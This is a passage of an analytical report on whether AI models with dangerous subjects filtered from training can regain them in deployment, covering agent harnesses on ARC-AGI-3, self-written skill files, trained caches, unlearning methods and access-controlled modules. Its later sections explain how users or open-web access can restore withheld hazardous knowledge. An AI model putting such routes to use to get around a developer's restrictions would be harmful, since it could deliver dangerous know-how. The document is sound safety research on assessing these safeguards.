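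Some models may also have practised on similar games. The foundation found that Gemini 3 used the colour code of an earlier ARC test in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model with a training cutoff before ARC-AGI-3's release has scored above about 30% on the official harness. It is therefore unclear how much of the later improvement comes from better learning and how much from exposure to the public games or imitations of them. The hidden games have different mechanics, which limits how much such practice could help, but practice would still teach a model to test each key and look for a goal.

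The games are also unusually easy to learn from. Their rules never change, the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the model finds out when it has finished a level. A mistake wastes only a few actions. ARC Prize itself says the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A doctor, by contrast, can't undo a treatment and may not learn for months whether it worked.

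### Writing a world model from experience

A model can also turn its experience into a program that predicts what each action will do. WorldCoder (2024) was an early system of this kind. It used a language model to write a Python simulator and revise it when its predictions failed, but a fixed procedure decided what to revise, and the researchers supplied a description of each state. Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, leaves both jobs to the model. The model works in a loop of four steps:

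1. It writes a program, P, that takes the current screen, an action and the program's own stored information, and predicts the next screen.
2. The harness replays every move so far and lists the ones that P gets wrong. The model revises P, ideally until none are left.
3. The model picks a target, which may be to finish the level or to test something it doesn't understand. A search algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the target inside P, which uses up no moves in the real game.
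4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as the screen differs from the prediction.

The division of labour resembles MuZero's, but the knowledge is in readable code.

Combining these results with OpenAI's gives four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same public games:

| Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3 |
| The same, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3 |
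| Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which can keep notes and run code | 62.3 |
| Schema | 96.7 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Anthropic's coding tool. These scores need some caution because they come from the public games, which are easier, and the foundation refuses to treat scores on them as a measure of progress. In the foundation's own trial, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but nobody else appears to have checked that score.

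Schema also helped on two other tests, so it is less likely to depend on tricks for particular games. In one, DiG-bench, the games consist of short strings of symbols with hidden rules, and the player loses lives for wrong answers. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of the 21 public games and lost 96 lives without Schema, and won 19 and lost 34 lives with it. At maximum effort, Astra won 19 without Schema, so the harness mattered less when the model could reason for longer.

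Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten longest public games:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against past moves | 62.3 |
| No search | 59.2 |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4 |

The last change hurt performance the most. In one game, the model assumed it could use a refuelling station more than once. Without the automatic stop, it continued for 42 moves after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station, and ran out of energy. Search helped even when the program was right. At the start of one level, a version without search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves, but it needed 233 actions to finish the level, compared with 65 for the full system.

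In Aguilar Martín's experiments, a model that had to infer a game's rules from recordings of random play mostly failed. The models in Schema are newer, which probably accounts for part of the difference. They also choose what to try next, so they can set up a situation that would settle a question instead of relying on a recording to include it. Stopping at the first failed prediction also helps when a program has passed every test but still lacks a rule. It can't prevent the first mistake, though. In a game, that mistake wastes one move, but in a domain where some errors are irreversible, it could leave the model no chance to try again.

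### Notes, programs and skill files

Long tasks produce more text than a context window can hold, and models use long contexts less reliably even when the text fits, as CL-bench showed. The model therefore has to select what to write down. Astra wrote its notes on ARC-AGI-3 in a shorthand it made up, with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a player's position and state. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate test, it built small libraries for individual games, including one program to find routes through a maze and another to predict where guards would walk.

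MazeBench, a 3D world of 256 rooms and 100 gems, tests whether such records stay useful. With Schema, Astra collected 33 gems in 36 hours and 27,819 actions. The top 50 human players collected a median of 29 gems and averaged about 66,000 actions each. Early on, Astra learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had summarised its context at least 20 times, Astra reached a new ice maze. It added the layout to its program, found a 38-move route, and followed it with no wrong predictions.

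Code also took up less space than prose. After about 20,000 actions, the program had 2,012 lines, while a version that kept written notes had 6,133. One function for sliding on ice applies to every icy room because the rule is exact, whereas notes tend to describe each room separately. What a negotiator learns in a year is less exact and would probably be hard to fit into a few thousand lines of code.

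Many agents now use skill files, short documents of instructions that the software adds to the prompt when relevant. People usually write these files, but in *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write their own from the long documents in CL-bench. One copy of the model writes practice tasks about a document, a second tries to solve them, and a third grades the answers. Other copies work out what the failures have in common and rewrite the skill file. After five rounds, the system retests all five versions of the file on a few of the hardest and easiest practice tasks and keeps the best one.

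The file raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Asking the model to write a skill file in one go raised scores by only about a point. More practice sometimes lowered the score, because the invented tasks became increasingly strange. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with files from the first round and 14.7% with files from the fifth.

In these tests the complete document stayed in the prompt alongside the skill file, so the gain shows what the file adds to rereading the document, not that a model could do without the document. The method also requires 25 practice answers per document and up to 50 more in the retest, all with the document in context. CL-bench asks fewer than four questions about each document on average, so the preparation could involve about 20 times as much reading as the questions themselves. The method would make more sense for a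 manual that a company uses every day.

A model can also use skill files written by another model. Files written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1 to 16.1%, almost as high as GPT-4.1's own files did. GPT-4.1's files raised GPT-5.1 only to 23.1%. If this holds for restricted models, an unrestricted model could write most of the instructions that a restricted one needs.

### Storing a text in a trained cache or in the weights

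Rereading takes a lot of memory because a transformer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, at each layer for every token in the context. It keeps them so that it doesn't have to process the text again for each new token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory for 128,000 tokens.

*Cartridges* describes how to replace this cache with a much smaller one. The model first writes questions and answers about short excerpts of the text. Training then adjusts the numbers in the small cache until the model makes nearly the same predictions with that cache in place of the excerpt as it does with the excerpt in its context. The model's weights stay frozen.

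On several tests with long documents, the trained caches were about as accurate as rereading the documents and used 38.6 times less memory on average. A cache trained only to predict the text, without the practice questions, could recite it almost perfectly but was poor at answering other kinds of questions about it. The method also works on texts too long for the context window. With a cache trained on all 484,000 tokens of the Kalamang teaching material, an 8-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window translated about as well as it did with a hand-picked 60,000-token selection in its context.

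*Cartridges* puts the cost of training one such cache at about 30 minutes on eight H100s, which are chips made for AI. Whether this is worth it depends on how often people use the text:

questions needed to break even = training cost / (cost of rereading − cost of using the cache)

In an invented example where training costs $10 and each question costs 2 cents with rereading or 0.1 cents with the cache, training breaks even after about 526 questions.

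*SIEVE* changes the model's weights, using the text and only three example questions. A model splits the text into separate rules or facts, writes thousands of new questions, and picks out those rules or facts that each question requires. Further training then teaches the model to give the same answers without this material in the prompt as it gives with it.

One test involved 30 rules for discounts in a shop. The trained model, which had learned from the original model's answers and no longer had access to the rules, was about 38% more accurate than the original model with all 30 in its context. The original model had seen only the rules that applied when it produced the training answers, so it had less to confuse it. Training on answers it gave with all 30 rules in context worked less well, with 30% of prices right instead of 36%.

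The results for longer material were weaker. On Kalamang, *SIEVE*'s method scored 24.5 with 16,000 generated questions, compared with 19.1 for a trained cache and 15.9 with no material. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this equals rereading the book or falls short of it. The method also failed with Llama 3.1 8B, which applied the discount rules only 4.5% of the time even with them in its prompt, and did slightly worse after training. A model that can't use a text in context can't produce good answers to learn from, so this kind of training can only store an ability the model already shows while reading.

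### The benefit of meeting a subject early in training

Experiments with small models suggest that missing a subject in pretraining leaves a restricted model at a modest disadvantage, even if it can train on that subject later. The models had a billion parameters and learned chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. Some trained on the specialist text only at the end. Others also saw it in pretraining, where it was repeated many times and made up a few percent of the data.

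After the final training, the models with early exposure had prediction errors 0.8% to 2.0% lower than those without it. They also scored up to six percentage points higher on test questions in mathematics and four in music theory. The models without early exposure needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same error. On proofs, a model with early exposure beat a model three times its size that had none.

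The early models also forgot less of their general knowledge during the final training, probably partly because they had less left to learn and so changed less. Mixing the specialist text with general text also seems to protect a model from memorising the specialist text. Models that saw the same collection over 30 times in pretraining could still learn from it in the final training, whereas models that saw it only in the final training began to overfit after about five passes.

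Early exposure helped most when the rest of the pretraining data had little in common with the subject. In a test of English-to-Japanese translation, researchers varied how much of the ordinary pretraining text was in Japanese. Early exposure to translated sentences reduced the error by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of that text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a restricted model learns more easily when related subjects stay in its data.

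None of these models was strictly a restricted model, since web text contains some chemistry and mathematics. The comparison is also between early and late training, so it doesn't measure what a prompt could do. Even so, late training recovered most of what early training provided, and in Bohnet and colleagues' planning tests, late training did far better than examples in a prompt. For a practised skill, then, whether a model trains or only reads may matter more than when it trains.

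### When learning in deployment becomes training

A system counts as trained if an optimisation procedure has adjusted numbers that the system will load again in later sessions. This test is better than the usual one, whether the weights changed, because it covers trained caches. *Cartridges* leaves every weight alone but uses the same procedure as ordinary training to set millions of numbers that affect all later answers. Both trained caches and *SIEVE* therefore count as training. Summaries, notes, programs and skill files don't, even if a system keeps them for years and they improve its performance more than training does.

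The line belongs there because a person can read a skill file, see which subject it covers, and delete one paragraph. A trained cache can't be read or edited this way, but it can be left out of a session, whereas new knowledge in the weights is present in every session. A model that has distilled a manual on the missing subject into its weights will answer questions about it closed-book, so its earlier closed-book score and the list of documents its developer left out of pretraining no longer describe what it knows.

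## Judging what a data restriction still secures in deployment

A hospital, a regulator or the developer may have to judge what a restricted model can do once people are using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such a model may still acquire a missing capability through tools such as online search. The assessor therefore has to examine the deployment as well as the model.

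### Five questions about a deployment

1. **What can enter the context?** The list should cover the user's messages and files, search results, tool outputs, text from other models, and notes saved from earlier sessions. Open-book tests show what the model can do with each kind of material.
2. **Who controls each source?** It may be the developer, the company running the model, the user, or anyone who can publish a web page. No benchmark answers this, so the assessor needs the system's settings and logs.
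3. **What related knowledge remains in the weights?** Closed-book tests on neighbouring subjects help here, as does a search of the remaining training data for fragments of the missing one. The more that remains, the more the model can probably learn from a short text.
4. **How long is the task?** Single questions say little about a plan with many steps. The assessor needs tests in which the model chooses a whole sequence of actions.
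5. **Can the user see the model's errors?** The best evidence comes from trials with the people who will use the model.

The last two questions affect each other. If a restricted model has to make 12 decisions in a row and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the task without a mistake about 54% of the time. If the user catches and fixes four out of five mistakes, only 1% of decisions stay wrong, and the success rate rises to about 89%. This helps a hospital that wants a useful assistant, but it also means that when a developer has left out a dangerous subject, a knowledgeable user can supply much of what the restriction took away.

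### A model without medicine in three deployments

Take a model whose developer filtered medicine out of the pretraining data token by token, as Rathi and Radford did, and left biology in. The assessor wants to know whether it could plan a patient's treatment. The answers to the third question are the same wherever the model runs: it still has biology and general reasoning. The other answers differ:

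| | Chat without tools | Curated library | Open web with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can enter the context | The user's messages and the model's replies | The same, plus a few hundred documents | Almost anything on the web, plus saved notes |
| Who controls it | The user | The hospital and the user | Website owners, the user, and the model through its notes |
| Typical task | One question | Several decisions about one case | Managing a case for weeks |
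| Who would notice an error | Probably nobody, if the user is a patient | A clinician, in many cases | Possibly nobody until the patient gets worse |

The evidence is most direct for chat without tools. Rathi and Radford's filtered models failed medical exams and almost always misused the medical terms they repeated from a question. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, which is worse for a patient who can't spot the errors. The restriction removes medical competence, but it doesn't stop the model from giving advice that sounds medical.

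Refusal training could help with that, but its success depends on how the developer filtered the training data. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, whereas the token-filtered models mostly told the two apart.

Even in a chat without tools, the user can supply missing information by pasting in a drug leaflet. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues handled technical abstracts, so the assessor should expect the model to pick up most facts that a leaflet states plainly. Without such material, a user will get very little medical information from a small model, and probably from a large one too, since the closed-book gap grew with model size.

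If the model reads from a curated library, somebody can check much of the material in advance. Titles aren't a reliable guide to what it contains, since a manual on stocking a hospital pharmacy may list the maximum dose of every drug. If the library contains step-by-step treatment protocols, the planning tests suggest that a strong model could follow many of them. CL-bench suggests that it would still overlook requirements buried in long documents. Protocols also rarely cover a patient with three conditions at once.

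Neither Rathi and Radford nor O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a library and asked it to plan, but an assessor could. Clinicians would write cases that require at least two documents and a judgement that none of them states, then grade the plans without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing the filtered model's grades with those of a twin given the same library would measure the remaining gap, G. If no twin exists, an ordinary model of similar general ability is a rough substitute. Repeating the test with one document removed would show how much the filtered model depends on that document.

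The restriction secures least when the model has access to the open web and a memory. The assessor should assume that the model can reach any published medical fact, and should test how well it finds and uses such facts. The evidence on this is indirect. The model may search badly because it can't judge which pages are relevant. Strong models did learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 by acting and taking notes, but a patient is much harder to learn from than a game.

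Memory also makes an assessment go out of date. After three months, the model's notes may contain a good deal of the medical knowledge that its developer left out of the training data. The assessor should test the model with its notes loaded, repeat the test at intervals, and read the notes. Deleting the notes returns the model to its original state, unless the company has since trained it on what the model read.

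### Unlearning can block reading as well as recall

All of this assumes the developer filtered the pretraining data. If the developer instead trained the model on medicine and then made it unlearn the subject, the results could be quite different, even if the closed-book scores were the same.

Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, tested whether models can still use unlearned facts when the prompt supplies them. They applied six unlearning methods to two models that had learned the answers in TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They then asked about the forgotten authors with and without a passage containing the answer. Every method made the models worse at using the passage. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the scores fell by 15.5% to 100%.

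These are the results for the three methods that best combined forgetting with general ability, as scored by another language model from 0 to 1:

| Model and method | No passage | With passage | With passage, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
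| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU, the method that turns a model's internal activity on unwanted text into something like noise, did the most damage. When the prompt contained the answer, the Gemma model produced strings of repeated word fragments. UNDIAL did less damage, probably because it trains the model towards new answers instead of only penalizing the old ones, but it also left more of the facts in the model.

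Peng and colleagues explain the damage by what these methods optimise. Most of them penalise the model for its behaviour on the text it should forget, and the penalty carries over to the same text when it appears in a prompt. Their repair adds a third term to the usual two:

total loss = −a × (loss on the facts to forget) + b × (loss on the material to keep) + c × (difference from the original model's answers when the passage is in the prompt)

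Training lowers the total, so the minus sign makes the model worse at recalling the facts, while the last term keeps it reading as it did before. With this term, scores with the passage rose to at least 0.95, and scores without the passage rose by only about 0.02 on average.

Peng and colleagues treat the loss of reading ability as a defect. They have in mind material such as a copyrighted chapter or someone's personal records, which a model shouldn't remember but a user may legitimately supply. A developer worried about a dangerous subject might want the model to read it badly, and so would leave out the repair. The study used models of at most 8 billion parameters and short, harmless facts, such as details about invented authors, so it isn't clear how well this would work for a subject as broad as medicine.

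Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report what looks like even stronger evidence that context can't restore what a model has lost. They put Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, through 100 successive unlearning requests, using a method that increases the model's error on the material to be forgotten. Accuracy on that material fell from 78.9% to zero, and including five examples of it in the prompt raised accuracy to only 0.01%.

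But the model had lost much more than the targeted material. In otherwise identical runs with slightly gentler settings, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model in that state can't use examples of anything, so its failure is weak evidence about whether context can replace missing knowledge. The five examples also came from the forgotten material in general and may not have contained the answers. Further training brought accuracy back to 78.2%, which suggests the method had suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

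Filtering has the opposite strengths. It leaves little hidden knowledge for later training to uncover, but it doesn't stop the model from using information about the subject in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had trouble with such passages only after circuit breaking. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another approach: confining knowledge of a subject to one part of the network so that the developer can delete it. The paper predicts that the resulting models will be as open to information in the prompt as filtered ones, and it too recommends removal as one layer of protection among several.

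An assessor who learns that a model "doesn't know" medicine should ask how the developer achieved that. If the developer used unlearning, an open-book test is essential, because the model could produce anything from nonsense to a nearly perfect score. A poor score is reassuring only if the model still understands texts on other subjects well.

### Whether the user could read the documents unaided

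Filtering can still be useful when a model can read whatever a user gives it, partly because supplying the missing material takes effort and computation. Someone has to find and select the right documents and put them in a usable form, and the model has to process them again in each session. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions, which include their biology test, cost over $200,000 to make, and they argue from this that collecting good material could be the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model. A collection for use in context could be much smaller, but it would need some of the same expert judgement.

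The user also depends on whoever supplies the information. A supplier can refuse, keep records, or withdraw access later, none of which is possible with knowledge already in the weights. This helps a lot if the documents are in a controlled archive, but hardly at all if they are on the open web.

The most ambitious argument is that a restricted model adds nothing when the user already has the documents. The user could read them without its help, so a model that only repeats their contents makes the user no more capable. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar point about search tools.

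This argument is convincing when the answer is a single fact on a single page, but weaker when the answer is spread across 40 papers. If each takes two hours to read, a person needs 80 hours, whereas a model could draft a plan from all of them in minutes. It can also help a user who already has the papers understand them, by explaining unfamiliar terms, comparing papers that use different methods, and applying their results to the user's case.

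How much time the model saves depends on the fifth question, whether the user can see errors. An expert might check the draft against the papers in 20 hours and save 60. A beginner can't check it without learning the subject, which could take 80 hours or more. The beginner may trust the draft instead, but then the result is only as good as the model's reading of the papers, and on tasks like those in CL-bench, the model would often miss something important. The restricted model may therefore save experts the most time, although they need the help least. It could make a larger difference for beginners, but only if it is reliable enough to use without checking.

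Testing models alone can't settle how much protection a data restriction still provides in deployment. A direct test would give the same documents and task to three groups of people: one with no model, one with the restricted model, and one with its unrestricted twin. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the restricted model still helps, and comparing the last two would show how much help the restriction prevents. The task would have to be harmless, so it would again need a stand-in subject such as ordinary medicine.

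### What developers filter, and what changes with open weights

OpenAI has described its filtering most concretely for gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt oss* page states that the company filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters built for GPT-4o that target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

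Halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject. The model was still trained on biology, only less of it, so gpt-oss isn't a restricted model in the strict sense for biology as a whole. OpenAI filtered the training data but did not mean to restrict what enters the model's context. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) presents the models as suited to agents that search the web and run Python code, and users are free to connect them to almost any source.

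Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found none that explained precisely what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. An assessor can't tell from these statements what a model lacks, and has to measure it with closed-book tests.

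The role of filtering depends on who holds the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download a copy, choose the software around it, give it any documents, and train it further. The developer can't watch what happens or recall the copies. The first two questions therefore have the same answers for every open-weight model, since anything can enter the context and the user controls it. The developer can rely only on the weights lacking knowledge that would be hard to put back. Filtering is valuable here because it held up under further training far better than the alternatives that O'Brien and colleagues tested.

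Users reach a closed-weight model through the developer's servers, so the developer can screen requests, limit tools, keep logs and shut down accounts. O'Brien and colleagues still see a use for filtering training data, because screening will sometimes fail and a model that lacks the knowledge can then reveal less. They also suggest that resistance to tampering could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, by showing that the model cannot do something, rather than merely refusing to.

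### Giving trusted users the missing knowledge

In a closed deployment, a company can also choose to supply the missing knowledge in context. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping dual-use knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would get a model that can read the relevant papers, while everyone else would get the same model without them. This works only because filtered models can use what they read, which also weakens filtering as a safeguard.

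Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the knowledge inside the network instead. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. For one main block and four modules, a layer's output is

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the main block, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology, only the main block and the virology module are active. The module always learns from the text, while the rest of the network learns from about half of it. Most of the specialised knowledge should therefore end up in the module, and switching that off should remove it.

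Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM matched separately filtered models on prediction error, for both the knowledge it removed and the knowledge it kept. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations after a single training run, whereas filtering would require training a new model for each combination.

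The evidence on learning from context suggests that a database is good for facts, and staff can read it, correct it and add last week's findings. It is probably worse at supplying practised skill, which a module can build up during pretraining. If a model with its module switched off behaves like the filtered models it resembles, it could still learn about the subject by reading a user's own files.

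Both designs need a way to decide whom to trust. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse risky biology requests, recommends removing one class of content from pretraining and opening another to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It also warns that scientists may share their login details, that institutions differ in how well they monitor, and that confirming who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend.

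A company would also need to know which of its controls is working. If an assistant gives an unhelpful answer about a virus, the cause may be missing knowledge, a refusal, or a filter applied to the finished reply. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) observes that existing benchmarks for biology assistants don't separate these causes. A data restriction may therefore appear effective only because the model refuses to answer, and a later update could remove that refusal.

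*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends keeping the most hazardous data used to train biological AI in trusted research environments. Approved researchers run their programs inside the environment, can't take the records away, and receive only outputs that have passed a risk check. The same rules could apply to using a language model with a restricted database, but the outputs would be harder to check than a table of statistics, which may reveal little about the underlying records. A model that answers questions from a document is meant to pass on its contents.
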